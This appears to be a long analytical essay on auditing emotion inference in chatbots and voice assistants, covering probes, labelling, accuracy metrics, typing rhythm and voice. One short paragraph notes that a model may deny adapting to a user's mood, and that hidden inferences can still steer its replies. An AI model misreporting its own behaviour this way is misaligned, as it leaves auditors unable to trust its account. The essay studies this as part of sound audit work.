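A probe may detect a topic when its builder thinks it detects a feeling. If most of the sad examples mention a funeral, the probe can score well by recognising funerals. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol. As the dose in the message rises from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active, although the user expresses no fear. The vector is responding to the danger, which may well improve the reply, but an auditor who logged this user as terrified would be wrong.

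Probes trained on artificial examples can also fail on natural text. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts with an added statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money." The probes for Llama scored 0.99 on more prompts of that kind but 0.43 on natural conversations, not far above the chance level of 0.34. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar failure in a probe meant to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state. It did far better than chance on dialogues held back from training, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content.

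A better test keeps the topic the same and changes the feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages from a user planning an anniversary party, identical except that the marriage has been going "really good" lately in one and "really hard" in the other. The "happy" vector was much more active before the reply in the "really good" version. The auditor should also run the reverse test, keeping the feeling the same and changing the topic.

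Asking the chatbot whether it adapts to the user's mood is a poor substitute for these methods. A language model can deny it whether or not the user's mood affected its answer, and a model behind a router may have no information about the router's decision. Holmov and colleagues point out that when a model is trained not to mention its inferences, they may still influence its replies while becoming harder to inspect. An admission is worth following up but, like a denial, needs checking against logs or contrasting prompts.

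Finding no difference can also mislead when the auditor has tried too few prompts. Suppose a product changes its response to 5% of upset messages. An auditor who sends 20 such messages has a 36% chance of seeing no change (0.95²⁰). With 60 messages, the chance falls to about 5%. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of message she sent. If she sends only polite complaints, she can't tell whether the product responds differently to despair. If she sends only single messages from fresh accounts, she will miss anything that builds up over a long conversation or carries over from an earlier one, as the safety summaries do. She should therefore report how many messages she sent, of what kind, and how small an effect she could have detected. If she does find a difference, she needs a further test, comparing outcomes for matched requests, to learn whether it is good or bad for users.

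## Judging a claim that emotion was inferred accurately

An auditor who has found that a product infers emotion still has to find out how often the inference is right. Suppose the company behind the bank's voice assistant advertises an emotion classifier that is "87% accurate". To get this figure, developers run the classifier on recordings that already have emotion labels, called the ground truth, and count how often its answers match. The figure depends on who labelled the recordings, who was speaking, where the recordings come from and how the developers counted the matches.

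### Whose label is the ground truth

A label can record what the speaker says she felt, what listeners think she felt, or what an experimenter tried to make her feel, for example by showing her a frightening film.

These labels often disagree. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on outside observers' labels against speakers' own reports. They measured the match with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions and reports are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was about 0 for arousal (how activated the speaker feels) and 0.3 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is), though the valence figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content mattered personally to the speaker. It probably does matter to a caller who has lost £900, so a classifier of this kind might predict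 fairly well how unpleasant she finds the situation. These results give no reason to think it could also predict her arousal, which distinguishes panic from gloom.

Outside readers can also miss emotion in written messages. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own labels for their customer-service messages with those of outside readers. Of all the messages that a customer labelled as annoyed or a reader labelled as neutral, 11.7% had both labels. If a company uses readers' labels as the ground truth, a classifier that calls these messages neutral is scored as correct.

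Self-reports have weaknesses too. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) kept posts that some writers seemed to have mislabelled, because nobody can check a feeling from outside. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, add that people may be biased or have little insight when they report their feelings. They also reject the emotion an experimenter meant to evoke as a substitute, because people react differently to the same film. Developers have a reason to avoid self-reports, since Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, cite a comparison of the three kinds of label in which self-reports were the hardest to predict.

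The right label depends on what the supplier claims to detect. Dawel and colleagues separate agreement from accuracy. If ten listeners all hear fear, they agree, but they are accurate only if the speaker is afraid. A supplier that used listeners' labels can fairly claim to detect how callers sound, but to claim that it detects how they feel, it needs the callers' own reports, though these are imperfect.

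### Do expressions reveal emotions?

The choice of label would matter less if people reliably showed what they felt. Psychologists have long argued about whether they do, mostly using evidence from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a large review by five researchers with differing views of emotion, tested the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression.

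Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for reading anger from a scowl. Angry people must usually scowl (reliability), and people who are not angry must rarely do so (specificity). Both patterns must hold across cultures and situations (generalisability). There must also be independent evidence that the scowling person is angry (validity). For reliability and specificity, Barrett and colleagues counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

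They concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from them. Barrett said in an article from the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They may instead cry, smile or widen their eyes, and they also scowl when concentrating.

Alan Cowen and three colleagues objected that the review had tested too narrow a theory. Their reply, *Mapping the Passions*, argues that people express dozens of emotions, often in blends, and that the failure of six stereotyped faces is weak evidence of what faces in general can reveal. They proposed looking for statistical regularities in large collections of expressions.

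Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) carried out such a search in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what those people felt. A statistical model could predict at least 12 distinct dimensions of reported emotion from the facial expressions. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who watched a video, the predictions correlated with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, where 1 would be a perfect match.

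With a single recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Even these figures measure how well one person's face predicts what viewers felt on average, not what that person felt. The setting was also favourable, because participants were told to use their faces expressively. Several of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, an emotion-AI company, though their weak results for individuals do little to promote the technology.

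Expressions may track feelings better when researchers follow the same person over time. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* did this with tennis players during competitive matches. The intensity of a player's positive feelings correlated with the intensity of their positive expressions at 0.58 after won points, and the correlation for negative feelings and expressions was 0.64 after lost points. But a tennis match gives people strong feelings and few reasons to hide them, so the link may be weaker in a phone call to a bank.

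By 2026 the two sides had moved closer on the main point. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues write in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (2026) that expressions are not a direct readout of an inner state and that people regulate them to varying degrees. Their co-author Disa Sauter also worked on the 2019 reply and the 2024 study. Dawel and colleagues call the link between faces and feelings above chance but "weak and variable". Researchers still dispute how much expressions reveal about emotion, and Lee, Hwang and Kim, in *From seeing to showing* (2026), call the question of whether faces reliably mirror emotions "highly contested". Researchers even disagree about what "emotion" should mean, according to The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025).

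The disagreement is partly about what counts as proof. Cowen and colleagues score their predictions against self-reports, whereas Barrett and colleagues would prefer evidence that doesn't rely on subjective reports. Product tests are unlikely to meet that standard soon.

An auditor can still use what both sides accept. A bank that averages thousands of calls to learn whether a new hold message annoys people relies on the kind of regularity that Cowen and colleagues found. The link is much weaker for individuals, so the supplier of an assistant that changes what it tells a caller because of how she sounds at that moment should provide evidence for that use. Evidence about faces doesn't show how well emotion can be inferred from voices or typing, so those signals need their own tests.

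### New people and ordinary settings

A classifier can score well by recognising people instead of emotions. Suppose 20 volunteers make 50 recordings each, and the developers pick a fifth of the recordings at random for the test. Nearly every volunteer will appear in both the training data and the test data. If one volunteer recorded mostly sad sentences, the model can learn to recognise her voice and label every recording of her "sad".

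A subject-independent test prevents this by keeping everything from the test speakers out of the training data. The same precaution matters for bodily signals, since Singh and colleagues note that age, fitness and health shift a person's baseline. A bank that answers calls from strangers needs a subject-independent accuracy figure. But developers of a watch that calibrates itself to its owner can fairly test it on people whose data it was trained on, as long as the test data come from later days than the training data.

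Singh and colleagues report that models trained on laboratory data often do worse in ordinary use. This is partly because many datasets contain acted expressions. Dawel and colleagues found that two-thirds of the studies of face perception published from 2000 to 2020 used photographs from one or more of just four sources, and most of those photographs were posed. Someone who poses a frightened face may not be afraid, so a classifier that labels the photograph "fear" has matched the pose and may be unable to detect the feeling.

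Posed faces are also unusually uniform. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that their expressions for the same emotion varied. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific.

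### How a score of 87% can be close to guessing

A recent study of hospital voice recordings shows how much the method of counting matters. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three free models, emotion2vec+, SenseVoice and FunASR, on 65 utterances by patients and their relatives. Up to six trained researchers labelled each utterance as happy, sad, fearful, angry, neutral or surprised, and the majority label was treated as correct. The majority label was neutral for 38 utterances (58.5%).

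SenseVoice and FunASR gave identical answers and each got 40 utterances right, a plain accuracy of 61.5%. Always answering "neutral" would have got 38 right, more than the third model, emotion2vec+, which got 36.

The same models scored between 85% and 87% on another measure, which the study calls macro-averaged per-class accuracy and defines as the average of the accuracies for the six emotions. Its formulas and discussion show that the accuracy for each emotion includes true negatives. For anger, a model gets credit for every non-angry utterance that it does not label angry. SenseVoice detected none of the three angry utterances but got credit for most of the other 62.

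When a model calls a sad utterance neutral, it is marked wrong on sadness and neutrality but right on the other four emotions, which inflates its score. If e is the share of wrong answers and k is the number of emotions, the score is 1 − 2e/k. SenseVoice got 25 of 65 wrong, which gives 1 − (2 × 25/65)/6, or 87.2%, the same figure as in the study. A random guesser, wrong five times in six, would score 72%, and a model that got every utterance wrong would score 67%.

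Recall is the share of utterances with a given emotion that the model correctly identifies. Averaging it over the six emotions is fairer to rare ones because each emotion gets the same weight. The table compares the three measures, and its last three rows were calculated from the study's label counts.

| | Plain accuracy | Per-class accuracy with true negatives | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
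| SenseVoice and FunASR | 61.5% | 87.2% | 24.6% |
| emotion2vec+ | 55.4% | 85.1% | 24.2% |
| Always "neutral" | 58.5% | 86.2% | 16.7% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |

SenseVoice found 37 of the 38 neutral utterances and half of the six happy ones, but none of the sad, fearful, angry or surprised ones. Yeung and colleagues warn that the high scores are misleading, and they present the study as a small pilot. The ground-truth labels were also unreliable. The median Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means that annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 means that they agree completely. Some of the errors attributed to the models may therefore be annotation errors. The models were also right or wrong together on 91% of the utterances, which shows that similar models can fail on the same cases.

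Recall alone can also be misleading, because a model that labels every utterance "fear" finds all the fearful ones. Macro-F1 guards against this by including precision, the share of utterances labelled "fear" that are fearful. For each emotion, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the emotions. The program that always answers "neutral" has an F1 of 0.74 for neutral and 0 for every other emotion, so its macro-F1 is 0.12.

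The names of these measures are unreliable. Yeung and colleagues use "unweighted accuracy" to mean plain accuracy in most of the study, but apparently average recall in one passage. An auditor should ask for the full table of true labels against predicted ones and can calculate any of these measures from it.

### Unequal errors across groups

An overall score can hide large differences between groups of users. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in speech emotion recognition, cites earlier work that found higher macro-F1 scores for female speakers. It also cites evidence that speech systems make more recognition errors on the voices of children and elderly people than on those of other adults. The raters who label the data can add their own bias, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) lists research that tries to balance fairness between speakers with fairness between raters.

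In the study by Cowen and colleagues, a single face predicted the average feeling only about half as well in Japan as in the United States. Models trained in one country also did worse in the other, mainly because Japanese participants showed many of the same expressions less intensely. Adjusting for each country's usual intensity removed much of the problem. A product could make the same adjustment, but it would have to know or guess the user's culture, and individuals differ from their national average. The Japanese figures come from just 61 people, so they only roughly indicate the size of the gap.

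Yeung and colleagues compared SenseVoice's accuracy for patients and relatives, but their paper reports conflicting results. One table gives 52% for patients and 71% for relatives, while the text gives about 62% for both. Whichever is right, the model recognised none of the patients' non-neutral utterances. A model that labels nearly every utterance "neutral" will look most accurate for the group whose speech is most often neutral, so an auditor should compare recall for each emotion within each group as well as overall accuracy. The auditor also needs the number of people behind each figure, since a group of 31 is too small for fine comparisons.

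### How many flagged users are really distressed

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a chatbot flags users who seem distressed, and 5% of its users really are. The detector has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it flags 70% of distressed users, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it correctly leaves 80% of the others alone. Among 1,000 users:

- 50 are distressed, and the detector flags 35 of them.
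- 950 are not distressed, and the detector flags 190 of them anyway.

The detector flags 225 people, of whom 35 are distressed. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are in the state, is 35/225, or about 16%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A supplier could honestly publish a much better figure for the same detector. In a test with equal numbers of distressed and calm people, 78% of those it flags would be distressed. The figure is better only because distress is ten times as common in that test.

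Barrett and colleagues call inferring happiness from a smile a reverse inference. Experiments often measure how likely a happy person is to smile, but a product depends on how likely a smiling person is to be happy. The two are easy to confuse, and a figure in Barrett and colleagues' review describes positive predictive value as the chance that an angry person is scowling, which is sensitivity.

A positive predictive value of 16% can still be useful. A flagged user is about three times as likely to be distressed as the average user, which may justify a gentler tone, since this does very little harm to the 84% of flagged users who aren't distressed. But a flag is a poor basis for transferring someone to a crisis line without asking. For half of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 96%.

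Specificity can also differ between groups. If the detector's specificity is 70% for people with a certain accent, it wrongly flags 285 of every 1,000 such users instead of 190, and its positive predictive value for them falls to 11%.

The problem is much worse for rarer states. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the original detector would be right about one in every 191 users it flagged. OpenAI's own detectors may raise far fewer false alarms, but an auditor would need to know their false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations to confirm this.

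## Inference from typing rhythm and typed words

Suppose the woman with the missing £900 opens the bank's chat window instead of ringing. The bank now has two possible signals, her words and her typing rhythm. The chatbot receives her words with every message, but the bank receives her typing rhythm only if code in the web page, app or keyboard records the time of each keypress. An auditor can look for that code. EU law can treat the rhythm as biometric data, but not the plain text.

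### From keypresses to a guess

Each keypress gives two times, when the key goes down and when it comes up. Suppose a user types "th", pressing t at 0 milliseconds and releasing it at 90, then pressing h at 140 and releasing it at 220. She held the keys for 90 and 80 milliseconds, left a 50-millisecond gap between them, and took 140 milliseconds from the first press to the second. Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), in *Keystroke Dynamics*, count six such intervals for any two keys, one for each pair of the four times.

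Longer stretches of typing provide further features, such as speed, pauses, the share of keypresses that are backspaces, and how often autocorrect makes a change, all of which a system can measure without reading the text.

To build a classifier, developers collect stretches of typing labeled by emotion, reduce each to a row of averages, and fit a model that predicts the label from the row. One common choice is a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and predicts the label that most of the trees give. A tree might first check whether the average gap between keypresses is over 200 milliseconds, then whether more than 15% of them are backspaces.

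Emotion is hard to infer from typing rhythm because rhythm is so personal. In the late 19th century, people could tell telegraph operators apart by their tapping, and security researchers now use typing rhythm to verify identity. A gap of 200 milliseconds between keystrokes may be slow for one customer and quick for another, so a sensible design compares each person with her own usual typing. The bank has no such baseline for someone who has never used its chat.

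### Where the figures of around 80% come from

In early experiments, typing looked like a promising way to infer emotions. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (Unni, Gowda and Smeaton, 2021) describes one by Epp and colleagues, who trained classifiers on typists' own reports of how they felt. Each classifier chose between two levels of a single state. Accuracy was 77% to 88% for six states, including nervousness, sadness and tiredness, and 84% for anger and excitement.

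Shadman and colleagues' survey also describes an experiment by Qi, Jia and Gao. Participants heard standardised sounds meant to evoke an emotion and typed a password on a keyboard that also sensed pressure. A random forest distinguished happiness, fear, sadness and disgust with 78.31% accuracy. This is arguably the more impressive result, because if the classes were equally common, guessing would be right 25% of the time here and 50% in a two-way choice. But it may not hold for a bank's customers, who type free text on ordinary keyboards and whose emotions have not been induced by sounds.

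Neither summary reports how many people took part, how common each state was, or whether the model was tested on people who weren't in its training data. A supplier who cites these percentages today is relying on old results and should be asked for a test of its own product.

Unni and colleagues ran a small test with two people, who typed about 50,000 keystrokes between them while wearing a heart-rate band. They timed the ten most common English letter pairs, such as "th" and "er", and found little correlation between changes in those timings and changes in heart rate variability, an indirect sign of stress. A test of two people can't settle much, and one participant typed none of the letter pairs in more than half of the five-minute windows.

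### Typing and feelings in daily life

Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022) ran a much better test in *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*. For two weeks, a phone app asked young Dutch speakers ten times a day to rate their valence, arousal, anger, anxiety, sadness, stress and happiness from 0 to 100. A custom keyboard recorded their typing, and each set of ratings was matched with everything typed in the half hour before and after it. This gave 3,929 stretches of typing from 59 people. The researchers compared each person with that person's own average, so that a naturally slow typist would not be mistaken for a sad one.

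The statistically significant correlations between typing behaviour and emotion were only 0.05 to 0.10 in size. People typed slightly fewer characters when they felt happier and slightly more when they felt angry. They held keys down for slightly less time when they were more activated. Anxiety, sadness and stress had no significant link to typing behaviour.

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in a rating (0.10²). Carlier and colleagues also trained models on part of the data and tested them on the rest, where typing behaviour predicted between 0% and 1% of the variation in each emotion. It predicted this little even with personal calibration: the models could weigh the features differently for each participant, and the same people appeared in the training and test data.

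I don't think this proves that typing contains no trace of a passing feeling. An hour is a long window, and someone who was furious at 3.10 may have calmed down by the 3.30 survey. The models were also simple linear ones. But a supplier who thinks a shorter window or a more sophisticated model solves the problem can and should test that against users' own reports.

### Following a mood disorder over weeks

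The more encouraging results are for conditions that change more slowly than feelings. BiAffect, a research project based at the University of Illinois Chicago, built a phone keyboard that records when people press keys and what kind of key they press, but not what they write. Its researchers want to monitor depression and bipolar disorder, in which episodes can last for weeks.

For the first study, *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata*, Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues (2018) lent phones to people with bipolar disorder for eight weeks. Trained staff rang them weekly and scored their symptoms on standard scales for depression and mania. Of the 19 people recruited, 9 provided enough data to analyse, which gave 64 weekly observations. Seven features of the phone data, including the phone's movement during typing, accounted for 41% of the variation in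 depression scores. Depression was worse in weeks with longer gaps between keystrokes, more autocorrections and more separate typing sessions.

The 41% is far higher than the 1% in daily life, but the two figures measure different things. A week of typing averages out thousands of small random variations that would hide any pattern in a single message. The 41% may also include lasting differences among the nine people, and it measures how well the model fitted the weeks the researchers used to build it. With seven features and 64 observations, some of that fit is probably due to chance.

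*Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), the larger BiAffect study, covered 128 adults and 2,948 observations over up to four weeks. It used a single feature, the share of each day's keypresses that were backspaces. That share averaged 16.5% among the 101 people with mood disorders and 14.5% among the 27 healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.11).

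Liu and colleagues then sorted the participants into three groups with low, medium and high backspace rates. The medium group had higher depression ratings than the low group, and the high group had higher mania ratings. But the high group had only nine people, and the researchers chose the number of groups partly by how well the groups matched the diagnoses, so that match is partly a result of their choice. They also compared the groups on ratings from the start of the study, which can show how people differ from one another but not whether a person's typing changes with their symptoms.

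The two studies found opposite links between backspace use and mania. In the 2018 analysis, which followed weekly scores in nine people with bipolar disorder, higher mania scores went with fewer backspaces. Zulueta and colleagues suggest this may reflect weaker self-monitoring. In the 2024 analysis, which compared people with a mix of diagnoses, those who used backspace most had higher mania ratings. Both results could be right because the analyses differed in whom they studied and what they compared, but a product with a fixed rule about what backspaces mean would still misjudge some users.

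This kind of research has clinical uses. *Keying Into Cognition* (2026) supports using phone typing to estimate processing speed and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions) in people with mood disorders, without giving them a test. A patient who agrees to this with her doctor may get help earlier. But these results don't support a company's claim that its chat software can detect when a user is upset at a given moment.

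### What else changes a person's typing

If the bank's customer types with one thumb while holding a baby, she pauses longer between keystrokes and makes more errors. A classifier trained on people typing with both hands may wrongly label this as distress.

Hand posture has a large effect on typing rhythm. The survey by Shadman and colleagues describes an experiment in which 28 people typed passwords on a phone in three different postures. Error rates in recognising people from their typing rose by 86% when the posture changed. Even apart from posture, the models made more than twice as many errors across sessions a week apart as within one session. So a shift in someone's rhythm from one week to the next is normal, even when they type the same words on the same phone. Other studies in the survey found that keystroke features vary significantly between devices and between upright and sideways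 screens.

Viviani, Liso and Craighero (2025), in *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function*, list text suggestions and the purpose of the typing among the things that affect performance. Autocorrect particularly distorts backspace counts. It lowers the count when it fixes "teh" before the typist does, and raises it when it keeps changing a surname into an ordinary word that the typist has to delete. Similarly, a customer writing in her second language may pause over every sentence without being anxious.

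Fatigue is harder to separate from emotion, because tired people are often also low or irritable. *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake* (2026) examines how interns' iPhone typing speed and deletions vary with time awake, as a possible measure of mental fatigue. Age and education may also explain differences in typing. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* (2025) looks for age effects in 177 people aged 14 to 69, and Tsimperidis and colleagues, also in the survey, guessed typists' level of education with more than 85% accuracy. If the same features serve as measures of tiredness, age, education and mood, a supplier has to show which one its model detects.

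Research often excludes the people whom these systems are most likely to misread. Zulueta and colleagues admitted only people without gross fine-motor impairments, and the age study excluded anyone with a physical disability, so neither can show how a mood classifier would perform for a user with a tremor or an injured hand. An auditor should test the system on such users separately, and a product that can't set a baseline for them should not infer their mood from typing rhythm.

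### How well models recover the writer's own emotion

A chatbot can respond to emotion using the user's words alone. Most research on emotion in text scores models against labels from outside readers, but two recent projects used labels from the writers themselves.

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 people supplied 729 of their own social media posts and chose the emotions in each from 27 options plus "neutral". Other people and five language models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the posts. The models' majority vote scored a macro-F1 of 0.40 against the writers' labels. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other human readers scored 0.28.

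The models did better than people, though neither did well. The models' advantage came from finding more of the emotions that writers had reported, with an average recall of 0.50 against 0.29 for the better group of readers. Precision was 0.38 for both, so for a typical emotion, most of the posts that the models tagged with it were by writers who had not reported it.

The posts help explain the low scores. Everyone did well when writers named their feelings or wrote something as plain as "thank you". But one person introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short, factual sentences with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other writers used emotional language and reported feeling neutral. A better model can't fully solve this problem, because the posts don't express everything the writers felt. The writers' labels may also be inaccurate, since the posts could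 be up to a year old and people may misremember what they felt.

The second project's task was easier. Teams in a 2026 research competition used short texts, either essays or lists of feeling words, to predict how the US service workers who wrote them rated their own valence and arousal. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 and came first overall among 25 teams. Their predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. These correlations reflect both differences between people and changes in the same person over time, so they don't directly measure how well the system detects a change in one user.

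The arousal result depended largely on writers whose earlier texts and ratings the model had already seen. In development tests, GPT-5 scored 0.67 for valence but 0.36 for arousal when it had only other people's examples to learn from. That is closer to the bank's position, since customers don't send it ratings of their feelings. The bank could probably tell from the customer's words that she is unhappy, but would be less able to tell whether she is panicking or worn out.

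Earlier ratings can also teach a model how someone uses a rating scale, which isn't the same as how they feel. One participant wrote "Happy, Respected, Hopeful, Energy, Active" and rated their valence 2 out of 4, the neutral midpoint. Without the participant's history, a model predicted 4, which most readers would find reasonable. With the history, it predicted 2 and was scored as correct.

A company can infer emotion from text without the most advanced model. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, with a dictionary of emotional ratings for words. The average correlation was 0.547, compared with about 0.61 for the winning system. A supplier could run a system that size cheaply on every message, so an auditor shouldn't rule out emotion inference just because a product has no large language model.

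### Predicting how a feeling will change

The competition also tested whether words can help predict how a message's writer will feel next, which is a different task from reading the message itself. Such predictions would matter to a company that wanted to time an offer, but the words were surprisingly little help.

A simple formula that used only the writer's previous rating predicted the next change in valence with a correlation of 0.615. Adding a numerical representation of the text lowered this to 0.430. Hryhoryeva and colleagues reached 0.675, the second-best valence result among 14 teams, with a model that used recent ratings and a learned profile of each user but no text. Recent ratings help predict the change partly because someone who has just given the highest rating can only stay there or come down. The test had only 46 cases, so small differences between the systems mean little.

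In *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Dinh (2026) tested a system that used newer language models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) without training them for the task, and it did worse than trained systems. Its predictions of short-term emotional changes varied far less than people's ratings did. A product that tries to predict a user's low moments may therefore gain more from a record of her past emotional states than from closer analysis of her current message. An auditor should ask whether the supplier keeps such a record, for how long, and which parts of the product can use it.

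### Words compared with rhythm

On these figures, words look far more informative than typing rhythm. GPT-5's correlation of 0.667 for valence means that it accounted for about 44% of the variation, while typing behaviour accounted for at most 1% in Carlier and colleagues' study.

The comparison overstates the advantage of words, however, because the service workers were answering the question "How are you feeling?", while Carlier and colleagues' participants were typing ordinary messages. When Carlier and colleagues counted emotional words, pronouns and similar categories in those messages, the counts also predicted only 0% to 1% of the variation. The same method predicted 10% of the variation in happiness when applied to voice recordings in which participants described what they had done and how it made them feel. Some of the advantage of words therefore comes from asking people about their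 feelings, and some presumably comes from language models inferring emotion from text better than word counts do. A fair comparison would run a current language model and a rhythm classifier on the same everyday messages, with the writers' own ratings of their emotions as the labels.

For the bank's chat, I still expect words to matter much more than typing rhythm. A customer reporting a theft has a reason to say what is wrong, and may well say how she feels. Timing her keystrokes is unnecessary if she writes that she is terrified. If she writes only "There is a payment I don't recognise", her rhythm is a poor guide to her feelings, and asking whether she is all right would be more accurate and less covert.

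## Inference from the voice

A customer who phones her bank gives its voice assistant the sound of her voice as well as her words. That sound varies in pitch, loudness, rate and voice quality. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and rate includes pauses as well as speed. Voice quality is how breathy, tense or hoarse someone sounds. Software can measure part of it as jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in pitch and loudness, respectively, from one vibration to the next.

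None of these features is specific to one emotion. Fear, anger and joy can all make a voice fast and high-pitched. Features also change for other reasons: a cold changes voice quality, and a bad connection makes people talk louder.

### How current systems combine sound and words

Researchers used to choose such features themselves and feed them to a classifier. Most now start with a large model that has learned the patterns of speech from recordings without emotion labels, then train it further on clips that people have labelled for emotion. WavLM, a popular choice, learned those patterns from more than 94,000 hours of speech.

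*Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system of this kind. A speech model turns the recording into numbers, and a text model does the same for the transcript. The system averages each set over the length of the clip, joins the two averages and passes them to a small network, which outputs a probability for each emotion. With Whisper as the speech model, adding the transcript raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402 in validation.

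### Why words matter more for valence

*Lessons Learnt* (Tzeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely recognised that estimates of arousal depend more on sound and estimates of valence more on words. This is probably because delight and fury can sound equally activated, while the words usually show which emotion it is.

Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested whether an emotion model uses a speaker's words as well as their tone. They transcribed podcast clips automatically, generated new recordings of the transcripts in a neutral synthetic voice, and ran the model on both versions. The concordance correlation coefficient between the model's predictions and listeners' ratings fell from 0.745 to 0.041 for arousal, but only from 0.634 to 0.386 for valence, even though the transcripts had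 an error rate of about 35%.

That model received only audio, so it had learned to pick up words from the sound. A supplier who says its product analyses "tone, not content" may therefore be wrong. Adding a negation to a neutral sentence also lowered the model's predicted valence, probably because podcast clips with more negations tend to have slightly lower ratings. So "I did not make this payment" might score as unpleasant in any voice.

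El-Tawil and colleagues found the same division on spoken monologues. WavLM matched observers' arousal ratings much better than two text models did (0.48 against 0.11), while the text models did better on valence (0.62 and 0.64 against 0.42). On podcasts, though, WavLM did slightly better on valence too.

The gain from adding a transcript to an audio system is less consistent. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that text raised the valence score by 0.033 and the arousal score by 0.016 in validation tests. On a separate test set, the system with text gained more on arousal (0.076) than on valence (0.020), though the systems with and without text may also have differed in how they balanced their training data.

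### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

The best public test of these methods on natural speech is a competition at Interspeech, a speech-technology conference. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), who ran it, report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. The recordings came from MSP-Podcast, a collection of short clips from English-language podcasts. At least five people rated the emotion in each clip, and none of the speakers in the test set appeared in the training data.

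One task was to classify the emotion in each clip as anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral. Teams could train on about 84,000 clips. The test set had 3,200 clips, 400 for each emotion, so random guessing would be right one time in eight. The organisers kept the test labels secret. Their baseline system had a macro-F1 of 0.329.

In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) describe the system that placed first of 166 entries. It had a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43.2%, so it named the wrong emotion for more than half the clips. It combined 14 models, most of which used both sound and transcript, with a final layer that learned how much weight to give each. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) came fourth with *ABHINAYA*, which had a macro-F1 of 0.418. They finished training one of its five models after the deadline, and the organisers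 scored the new version at 0.440.

Dutta and colleagues also published F1 scores for each emotion on a balanced validation set. The table compares their better speech-only model, a text-only model trained for the task, and the full system.

| | Speech only | Text only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
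| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Disgust | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Fear | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Contempt | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Fear, the emotion that matters most in the bank's fraud calls, is among the worst recognised. The text-only model did better on it than the speech-only one, so the words "I'm scared they'll take the rest" may be more useful to the bank than a trembling voice. Fear was also rare in the training data, with 1,120 clips against 29,243 neutral ones. A bank with thousands of labelled fraud calls could probably improve on the score of 0.26.

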